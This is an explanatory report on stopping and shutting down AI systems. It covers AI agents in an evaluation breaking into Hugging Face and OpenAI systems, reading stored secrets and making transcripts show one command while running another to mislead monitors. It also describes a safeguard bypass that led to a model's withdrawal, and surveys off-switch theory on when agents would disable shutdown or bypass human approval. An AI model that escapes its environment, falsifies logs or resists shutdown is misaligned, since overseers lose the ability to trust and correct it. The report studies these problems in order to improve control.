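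On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its own role only after a separate alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

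On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and found that some of the credentials OpenAI had recovered were ones Hugging Face already knew an attacker had taken. The source of the attack had remained unknown for about nine days after the first break-in and a week after Hugging Face ended the attack. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

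The stop also took time to complete. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had missed.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would be a large improvement, but the staff who received the June alert had decided to let the run continue, and better monitoring would not necessarily have changed that decision.

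Under its new response rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas in June it seems to have allowed the run to continue. A response within an hour would probably have limited the July attack, since the agents needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and tools to halt every evaluation of a given type.

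The outside investigators did not test these claims about monitoring in their published investigation. They and OpenAI agreed to exclude the company's safeguards and response from the review. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on one of the two models involved in the attack to analyse a huge volume of records, and they warn that it often made mistakes.

Another difficulty was that the agents had developed ways to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, although all the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators could not rule out subtler changes to the transcripts they received. If an agent can alter the evidence of its actions, monitoring needs at least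 one source of information that the agent cannot reach.

Lawmakers responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. Its possible triggers include an AI system's attempts to evade shutdown, at least ten deaths, or $100 million in damage, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). By the time the threshold for deaths or damage was met, much of the harm would already have happened.

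### A marked button that nobody pressed

OpenAI's staff had to interpret unfamiliar evidence, but people can also fail to stop a machine when the danger is obvious. The man who died after his shirt caught in an escalator near Boston fell at Davis station shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026. Perez, citing local news reports, writes that two riders pulled at him briefly and then moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

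The button was beside the passing riders and would have worked almost immediately, so nearly all the delay came from people recognising the emergency and deciding to act. The riders who pulled at the man evidently saw that he needed help, but they may not have thought of stopping the machine. By contrast, Perez cites research in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts caught on camera.

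Clearer training might help, as might an escalator that detects trapped clothing and stops by itself. But making the buttons easier to press risks more unnecessary stops, which can throw riders off balance and injure them.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of AI incidents suggests that missed stops are common. It used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 of the database's 1,480 incidents to develop the coding rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. After removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, Perez had 1,213 left.

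In 972 of the incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In the 241 incidents with a stop, companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and infrastructure providers cut off the system in 34. Technical stops that acted inside the system in real time occurred in only 32.

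For the incidents without a stop, the models also judged whether one had been possible. In 340, somebody could have used an existing stop but did not, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez divided these into cases that lacked the legal or institutional authority to use an existing technical means and cases that lacked the technical means itself:

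| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The missing element also depended on how independently the system acted. Authority was missing in 87% of these cases involving systems that were not agents, but in only 14% of those involving agents. There were only 35 agent cases, and 30 of them lacked the technical means. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about how easily a company could stop something like the accounts agent.

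In some of the 972 incidents, nobody had a realistic chance to intervene. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky, killing the driver. The study classifies this as an incident without a stop and attributes it to missing technology. To work quickly enough, a stop would have had to be part of the car's own hazard detection. The 80% figure therefore covers accidents that lasted seconds as well as systems that ran for years.

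The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on whether and how a system had been stopped in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez resolved disagreements using rules set in advance and personally decided the hard cases. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five.

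The finding that authority was usually missing depends partly on a coding choice. Perez counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms as cases of missing authority because they mainly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that worked across borders. But Perez acknowledged in the coding rules that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave more weight to that difficulty would classify many of these cases as technical. Perez also has no measure of how often the models agreed on this distinction.

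The overall rate seems more robust than the explanation for it. Perez reports that resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share of cases without a stop from 80% to about 86%, although neither figure corrects for successful stops missing from the database.

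## What happens after a stop

A stopped system can still do harm if the stop leaves it in the wrong condition. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. As Perez recounts, the engineer set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep them pressurized. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. The air pressure leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

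Shutting down the engine was the right response to the locomotive fire, but the engine was also helping to hold the train in place. Canada's transport regulator responded with rules on how railways must secure unattended trains. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. Both depend on what the system was doing and who was relying on it.

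### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Each has a rough counterpart for an AI agent:

| Category | Machine | AI agent | What the stop leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End the program and revoke its credentials immediately | Possibly a half-finished action and incomplete logs |
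| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Block new actions, finish or undo the current one, save a record, then end the program and revoke its credentials | A tidy record, but perhaps one more harmful action |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Suspend the agent with its memory and logins intact | An agent that can resume at once, including by mistake |

A machine may stop sooner if it keeps power at first, because its motor can brake a moving part such as a heavy saw blade. But an emergency stop must cut the power, either immediately (category 0) or once the machine has stopped (category 1), because a machine that still has power could start moving again.

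For an agent, the choice between a controlled stop and an immediate cutoff depends mainly on how much its operators still trust the program that runs it. A controlled stop relies on that program to finish the current step and then do nothing else. Operators can limit the risk by setting a time limit, such as 30 seconds, after which they cut it off. If an attacker may have taken over the program, operators should cut it off immediately, even if that leaves work half-finished.

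Suspending an agent works well when staff need a few minutes to check something. The longer the suspension lasts, the less the agent's record matches the world. For example, a clerk may pay an invoice by hand during the suspension, and the agent could pay it again if it resumes where it left off.

### A half-finished payment and a half-finished move

Suppose the accounts agent pays an $8,000 invoice in two steps. It sends the payment to the bank, then marks the invoice as paid in the ledger. If staff end the program between the two steps, the supplier has its money but the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid. Whoever takes over the work may pay the supplier again. An orderly stop would let the program update the ledger before it ends.

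The company can also make abrupt stops less dangerous. If every payment carries a unique reference, the bank can reject a second payment with the same one. If the program records each payment before sending it, staff will at least have a list of payments to check with the bank.

An interrupted file move is harder to clean up. Suppose the agent is moving 10,000 contracts to a new server. For each one, it copies the file, checks the copy, deletes the original and updates an index. Staff end the program while it is working on file 6,201. The first 6,200 contracts are on the new server and the last 3,799 are on the old one. File 6,201 may be only partly copied, on both servers, or on the new server but missing from the index.

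An orderly stop would deal with file 6,201 but would still leave the contracts split between two servers. Staff would then have to complete the move or reverse it. A better design would copy and check all 10,000 files, switch the index to the new server in a single step, and delete the originals last. Staff could then stop the agent at any point before the switch and still have a complete set of contracts on the old server.

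Orderly stops also work better when the steps are small, because the system finishes its current step before stopping. Finishing a single payment is a modest risk, but finishing a batch could send out all 300 payments in it.

### Driverless cars that stop in traffic

For a driverless car, engineers call a safe state a "minimal risk condition." In ordinary traffic, this often means pulling over instead of stopping in a lane, but after a crash, pulling over can be more dangerous.

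On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall report to the federal road safety regulator, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and tried to move the car out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

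Cruise's software applied a rule that suits most minor collisions to one it didn't suit. A rule of always staying put would have avoided the dragging, but it causes trouble when many cars follow it at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests came in at once that some answers were late, and although each car was waiting safely, together they made the congestion worse.

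On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reported no injuries. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the idling cars drained their batteries and blocked traffic for hours. Much like machines in a category 2 stop, the cars kept their power on after stopping, but only as long as their batteries lasted.

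Waymo had more warning on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. Reducing the fleet early probably prevented more incidents like these, because a car already at its depot doesn't need a safe place to stop.

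### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order of June 2026 concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two were versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, went on general release on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

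On Thursday evening, 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

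The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A log kept by the software developer Willison (2026) shows that the stop came between 9:57 p.m., when Fable 5 answered a test message, and 9:59 p.m., when it returned an error. In the error message, Anthropic told users to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, so they at least had a fallback. Someone chatting with the model could easily switch, but an agent in the middle of a long task might have left its work half-finished, like the accounts agent's file move.

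#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would have been unnecessary if the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself.

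In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision came from the government's own assessment of the risks, not from a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review the order, and that Kessler said the law did not require a review.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and it revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases by leading AI developers. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's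 report and also thought the government had overreacted.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but its tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was not very dangerous in itself. They are weaker evidence against the worry that somebody would find a broader bypass, which Anthropic itself expected to happen eventually. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders can't judge how serious or imminent it thought the danger was.

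#### A stop much wider than the danger

The government was worried about what the model could do, but it used export-control law, which separates users by nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law novel, partly because the Commerce Department had advised that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

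Because Anthropic could not separate its users, the stop also affected people whom nobody considered a threat. American businesses lost access to the models, as did allied countries that used them for cyber defence. The order may also have hindered the repair, since it applied to any foreign employees Anthropic needed to work on the models.

Fable 5 already passed risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could perhaps have done the same with all requests involving code until it had a fix, leaving the rest of the service running. That might have dealt with Amazon's bypass, but it would not have satisfied an order about nationality.

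#### Restoring access in stages

Anthropic and the government negotiated the terms of the restart after the models were offline. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The permission covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, which made a partial restart practical because Anthropic had to check only which organisation a user belonged to.

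Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a stop and the new ones a restart. Axios also found it unclear how the company had resolved the government's concerns.

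Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to future models, along with staff time and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but a company whose best products are offline is in a weak position to refuse such requests. Setting the conditions for lifting a stop in advance would make it harder for a government to ask for more than a fix to the problem that caused it.

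### Who waits while the benefits system is off

Anthropic's users could switch to an older model, but a person waiting for a benefit decision usually has nowhere else to go. Suppose the benefits system handles 5,000 claims a week, of which 4,500 are valid, and each valid claim is worth $400 a week. The office has ten caseworkers, who can each decide 100 claims a week. If it stops the system, it has four main fallbacks:

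| Fallback | Who waits | Who bears the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide the claims | About 4,000 more claimants each week | Claimants whom hurried staff misjudge |
| An older version of the software | Nobody, if it still works | Claimants affected by its known faults |
| A simple rule, such as paying everyone and checking later | Nobody at first | Taxpayers, then anyone who has to repay money |
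| No decisions | All 5,000 claimants each week | Nobody receives a wrong decision, but valid claimants go without money |

Paying one week's claimants for a week under the simple rule would send $200,000 to ineligible people. Making no decisions would keep $1.8 million from people entitled to it. They would presumably get the money later, but some might already have missed their rent.

Paying everyone is therefore a reasonable choice for a short stop, as long as the office decides beforehand how it will handle overpayments. If it demands the money back from people who claimed honestly, it will put them in debt because of its own emergency. A rule can also be simple and bad, as Robodebt's income averaging was.

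Relying on staff leaves 8,000 undecided claims after two weeks. Caseworkers can't shorten the queue, but they can reduce the harm by deciding the claims of people with no other income first. The older version is the best fallback if a recent update caused the fault, but it is useless if it has the same fault.

### Why stopping becomes more expensive

When the office first installed the system, it might have had 50 caseworkers, enough to decide all 5,000 claims by hand each week, so a two-week stop would have left no backlog. The software then took over their work, and the office let 40 of them go. With only 10 caseworkers left, the same stop leaves 8,000 claims undecided, even though the software and the number of claims have not changed.

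Losing experienced staff also affects the decision to stop. In the earlier example, a stop that cost $2 million was worthwhile if the probability of a real fault was above 4%. If the loss of staff raises the cost to $10 million, the threshold rises to 20%, and the office should ignore some warnings it would once have acted on. The harm from a fault may also grow if the system takes on more work, so the threshold rises only if the cost of stopping grows faster than the harm.

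People can quickly come to depend on an AI system. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the loss as "deeply jarring" for developers and other early users. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the order also gave other countries a reason not to build on American AI. Using a second supplier would make them less vulnerable to a stop like this.

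A spare AI model does not help if the stopped system controlled something physical. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which might take days to recover. A loss of supply on this scale is plausible, since a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026. The fallback is stored water, which somebody has to set aside beforehand.

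The welfare office could slow its growing dependence on the system by switching it off for one day each month. Some claimants would wait an extra day, but caseworkers would stay in practice and managers would learn how many claims staff can decide without it. The office would also be less afraid to order a stop it had practised.

### Starting again

Aviation has a well-developed procedure for returning a stopped system to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The fault lay in how flight-control software interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so the repair included new training as well as new software. When the FAA lifted the order in November 2020, it required specific corrections to every aircraft "before further flight".

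The FAA had not set a date for the aircraft's return. Perez explains that the return depended on proof that the risk was gone, not on the end of the accident investigation. Perez found no AI law that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

For the benefits system, the evidence could come from running the repaired software on real claims without letting its answers take effect, then comparing those answers with careful decisions by staff. If a bad update had raised the error rate from 2% to 30%, a sample of 200 claims would easily show whether the repair had worked, because staff would expect about four errors after a successful repair instead of 60. Detecting a smaller fault takes much longer, because distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 3% one with reasonable confidence requires well over a thousand claims.

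The office should also restart the system gradually, beginning with automated payments and adding refusals later. If the repair has failed and 30% of decisions are still wrong, clearing the backlog of 8,000 claims in one night would produce 2,400 wrong decisions before staff arrived the next morning.

The person who can stop the system need not be the one who can restart it. A technician may have to stop it within minutes, but a restart can usually wait for someone more senior to decide. A manager who faces daily complaints about the backlog is poorly placed to make that decision alone. Lutnick both imposed the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and decided when to lift them.

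Repairing the software does not correct the decisions it has already made. In the earlier example of a bad update, the system made 2,500 decisions before the stop, and 720 uncorrected errors went out. Nobody knows which decisions are wrong, so staff have to reopen all 2,500 cases. At 100 cases a week each, the ten caseworkers would need two and a half weeks, during which they could not decide new claims. The office can limit the harm by suspending debt collection and benefit cuts in those cases until staff have checked them. If an abrupt stop destroyed the logs, staff may not know which cases to reopen.

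## Whether an AI agent has reason to let itself be stopped

Engineers put stops outside the model so that they work without its cooperation. But a capable agent might still reach the controls, or avoid alarming the people who would use them. Researchers have therefore studied which goals, beliefs and training methods would leave an agent with no reason to interfere with a stop. Here, an agent has a reason to disable its off switch if doing so leads to outcomes it ranks higher, whether or not it feels anything about shutdown.

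### Self-preservation without a survival instinct

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. In Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with colleagues including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, explains that even a robot that doesn't care whether it lives or dies must avoid death if dying would prevent it from achieving its goal.

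Suppose the accounts agent's only goal is to pay 300 invoices by Friday. It estimates an 80% chance of finishing if it leaves its off switch alone, because a manager might stop it, and a 95% chance if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch therefore serves its goal better, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

The argument applies only to systems that can predict the effects of a shutdown and choose actions that make one less likely. A spam classifier makes no plans. The benefits system only decides claims, so it cannot represent its own shutdown, let alone prevent it. A chess program plans only moves on the board. Officials may find such systems hard to stop, as with Robodebt, but not because the software resists them.

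An agent can learn to avoid something like death without an explicit plan to survive. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment in which curiosity-driven agents played video games. The agents avoided dying even when death only returned them to the start, because the start had become too familiar to be interesting.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the argument shows as much as people think. An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, could conflict with self-preservation. Thorstad points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that we can't predict what such an agent will do without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each. If the accounts agent cares enough about obeying its manager, it won't disable the switch to improve its chance of finishing the invoices by 15 points.

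Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI threatens human survival because people couldn't shut it down in time. That claim depends on agents resisting shutdown even when continuing would cause a catastrophe, which would also ruin most goals an agent might have. This is a good objection to a quick argument for extinction, but it is less reassuring about the accounts agent, which could disable its switch to finish the invoices without ruining its own goals.

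### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed giving an agent the goal of benefiting a human, but leaving it uncertain about what the human wants. Their Off-Switch Game has one agent, one human and one proposed action. The action is worth *U* to the human, who knows *U*, while the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent can:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*];
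- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either approve it or switch the agent off.

A faultless human approves the action when *U* is positive and switches the agent off when *U* is negative. The result is *U* or 0, whichever is larger, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, its average can't be less than the value of acting or of switching off. If the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

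Suppose the accounts agent is considering a large early payment to a supplier. It thinks *U* is +10 with probability 0.6, because the company would get a discount, and −20 with probability 0.4, because the company might need the cash. Then:

- acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2;
- switching off is worth 0;
- deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent has a reason to keep its off switch working because the manager knows something it doesn't. If the manager decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth −1, half the value of acting, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. The same is true if lightning might trip the switch, because that would also be random.

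If the agent were certain that the payment was worth +10, acting and deferring to a manager who never made mistakes would both be worth 10. Even a tiny chance that the manager would refuse by mistake would make acting better. An agent that is certain of its goal therefore has a reason to keep the switch only if it also thinks the human never makes mistakes.

The game assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the human. It doesn't show how to build such an agent, and the result doesn't apply to one whose only goal is to pay as many invoices as possible.

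### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the payment is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

The agent should defer as long as this is more than 0, the value of switching off. If it is more confident, and thinks the payment is good with probability 0.9, deferring is worth 9 − 11*e* and acting is worth 7:

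| Chance that the payment is good | Act | Switch off | Defer | Agent defers if *e* is below | Above that, it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | 3/7, or 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11*e* | 2/11, or 18% | Acts without asking |

The confident agent is the more worrying of the two because it bypasses a manager who is right more than 80% of the time.

Wrong refusals and wrong approvals also have very different effects. Suppose the manager refuses a share *r* of good payments and approves a share *m* of bad ones. For the confident agent, deferring is better than acting by 2 × (1 − *m*) − 9*r*. If the manager approves everything, *m* = 1 and *r* = 0, so the difference is zero. The manager is then useless as a check, but the agent has no reason to bypass it. Wrong refusals do give the agent a reason to bypass the check. If the manager approved 86% of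 bad payments, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the agent would have a reason to defer only if the manager refused fewer than about 3% of good ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent sometimes should not defer. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also analyse a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is:

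Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ measures how quickly the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains from the human's knowledge, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

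Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies makes worse choices. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The model also leaves out the possibility that an agent with other ways to learn what the human wants might disable its switch, gather that information, and decide for itself.

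Later papers extended the result to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the agent estimates the human's preferences with a machine learning model. If the human is not fully rational, the agent refrains from disabling its off switch only if that model allows for uncertainty. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on models that give a single best estimate.

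### Neth's objections

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small amount of human error can be enough to make an agent stop deferring. In its example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should ask.

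But the line may be noisy, or Alice may be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading with probability *ε*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, which falls below 40 once *ε* exceeds about 1.2%. Rob would still like to hear Alice's answer, but only if it could ignore it. At a 2% error rate, Rob would not be deferring to Alice, because it would book the hotel even if she said no.

The threshold is so low because Rob has little to gain by asking. It is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and an unwanted booking would lose only 5 on average. An agent that recognised a serious danger would have less reason to act on its own. If the bad outcome of the accounts agent's early payment were −1,000 instead of −20, even the confident agent would expect to lose 91 by acting. It would defer to the manager if the manager's error rate was below about 8%, and otherwise switch itself off.

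The problem is that the agent makes these estimates itself. Neth imagines Rob considering a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident that people would accept this and thinks they might give misleading answers, it could go ahead without asking. The Off-Switch Game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. Neth argues that they would instead have to give the agent the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

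Neth's other objection is that an agent might have reason to avoid the information. The Off-Switch Game resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, under which free information never makes a decision worse on average. That theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain it will revise its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes do better to avoid information, because it might mislead them. Exact conditionalization is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent couldn't be certain of following it.

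These objections show that deference isn't guaranteed, but an agent could still defer nearly all the time. Neth replies that a single failure to defer might be irreversible, and that nobody has shown such failures to be rare. Neth also concedes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. This limits how far both the objections and the original theorem apply to those models, since both describe idealised agents.

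### When the agent and the human know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI assistant doesn't know that, but it has the deletion code and can tell whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

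| | Old code | New code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant can take this risk because old code does little damage on the wrong version, whereas new code crashes the computer.

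An assistant that could tell the human which code it had would have no reason to act alone. The human would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. In general, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision.

Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, giving the agent less, or allowing limited communication between them can make the agent defer less often. More information or communication never lowers the average value the two can achieve, but achieving a higher value may require the agent to act alone more often.

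In this game the human benefits when the assistant acts alone. An outside observer would have trouble telling this assistant from one that bypassed the human for a bad reason. It is therefore better for the accounts agent to send the manager a proposal that includes the invoice, the bank balance and its doubts than to just ask for permission, provided the manager reads the proposal.

### How interruptions bias learning

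An agent can also learn by trial and error to avoid interruptions. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that have led to more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, its owner shuts it down outside and carries it in to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. A trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay indoors and avoid the more important job, which its owner did not intend.

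An agent that learned to avoid places where people interrupt it would be harder to control. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the way the agent chooses actions, not as part of the task.

Whether this works depends on how the agent updates its estimates. Many algorithms keep a score *Q* for each action in each situation, which estimates the reward that will follow. After every step, two common algorithms adjust the score towards different targets:

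- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* × (the score of the best next action).
- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* × (the score of the next action the agent actually takes).

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot is outside, where carrying a box has a score of 1 and standing still has a score of 0. A person interrupts the robot and makes it stand still. Q-learning still uses the 1, because carrying the box remains the best action, so the interruption doesn't lower the score for going outside. Sarsa uses the 0, which lowers that score.

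Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. In their example, one route gives a reward of 1 at every step but passes through a place where a person may interrupt the agent, while another gives 0.9 at every step with no interruption. With *γ* = 0.5, the first route is worth 2 if the agent is not interrupted, and the second is worth 1.8. If the person interrupts at least half the time, the first route is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to take the second. A modified version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible because it learns using the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

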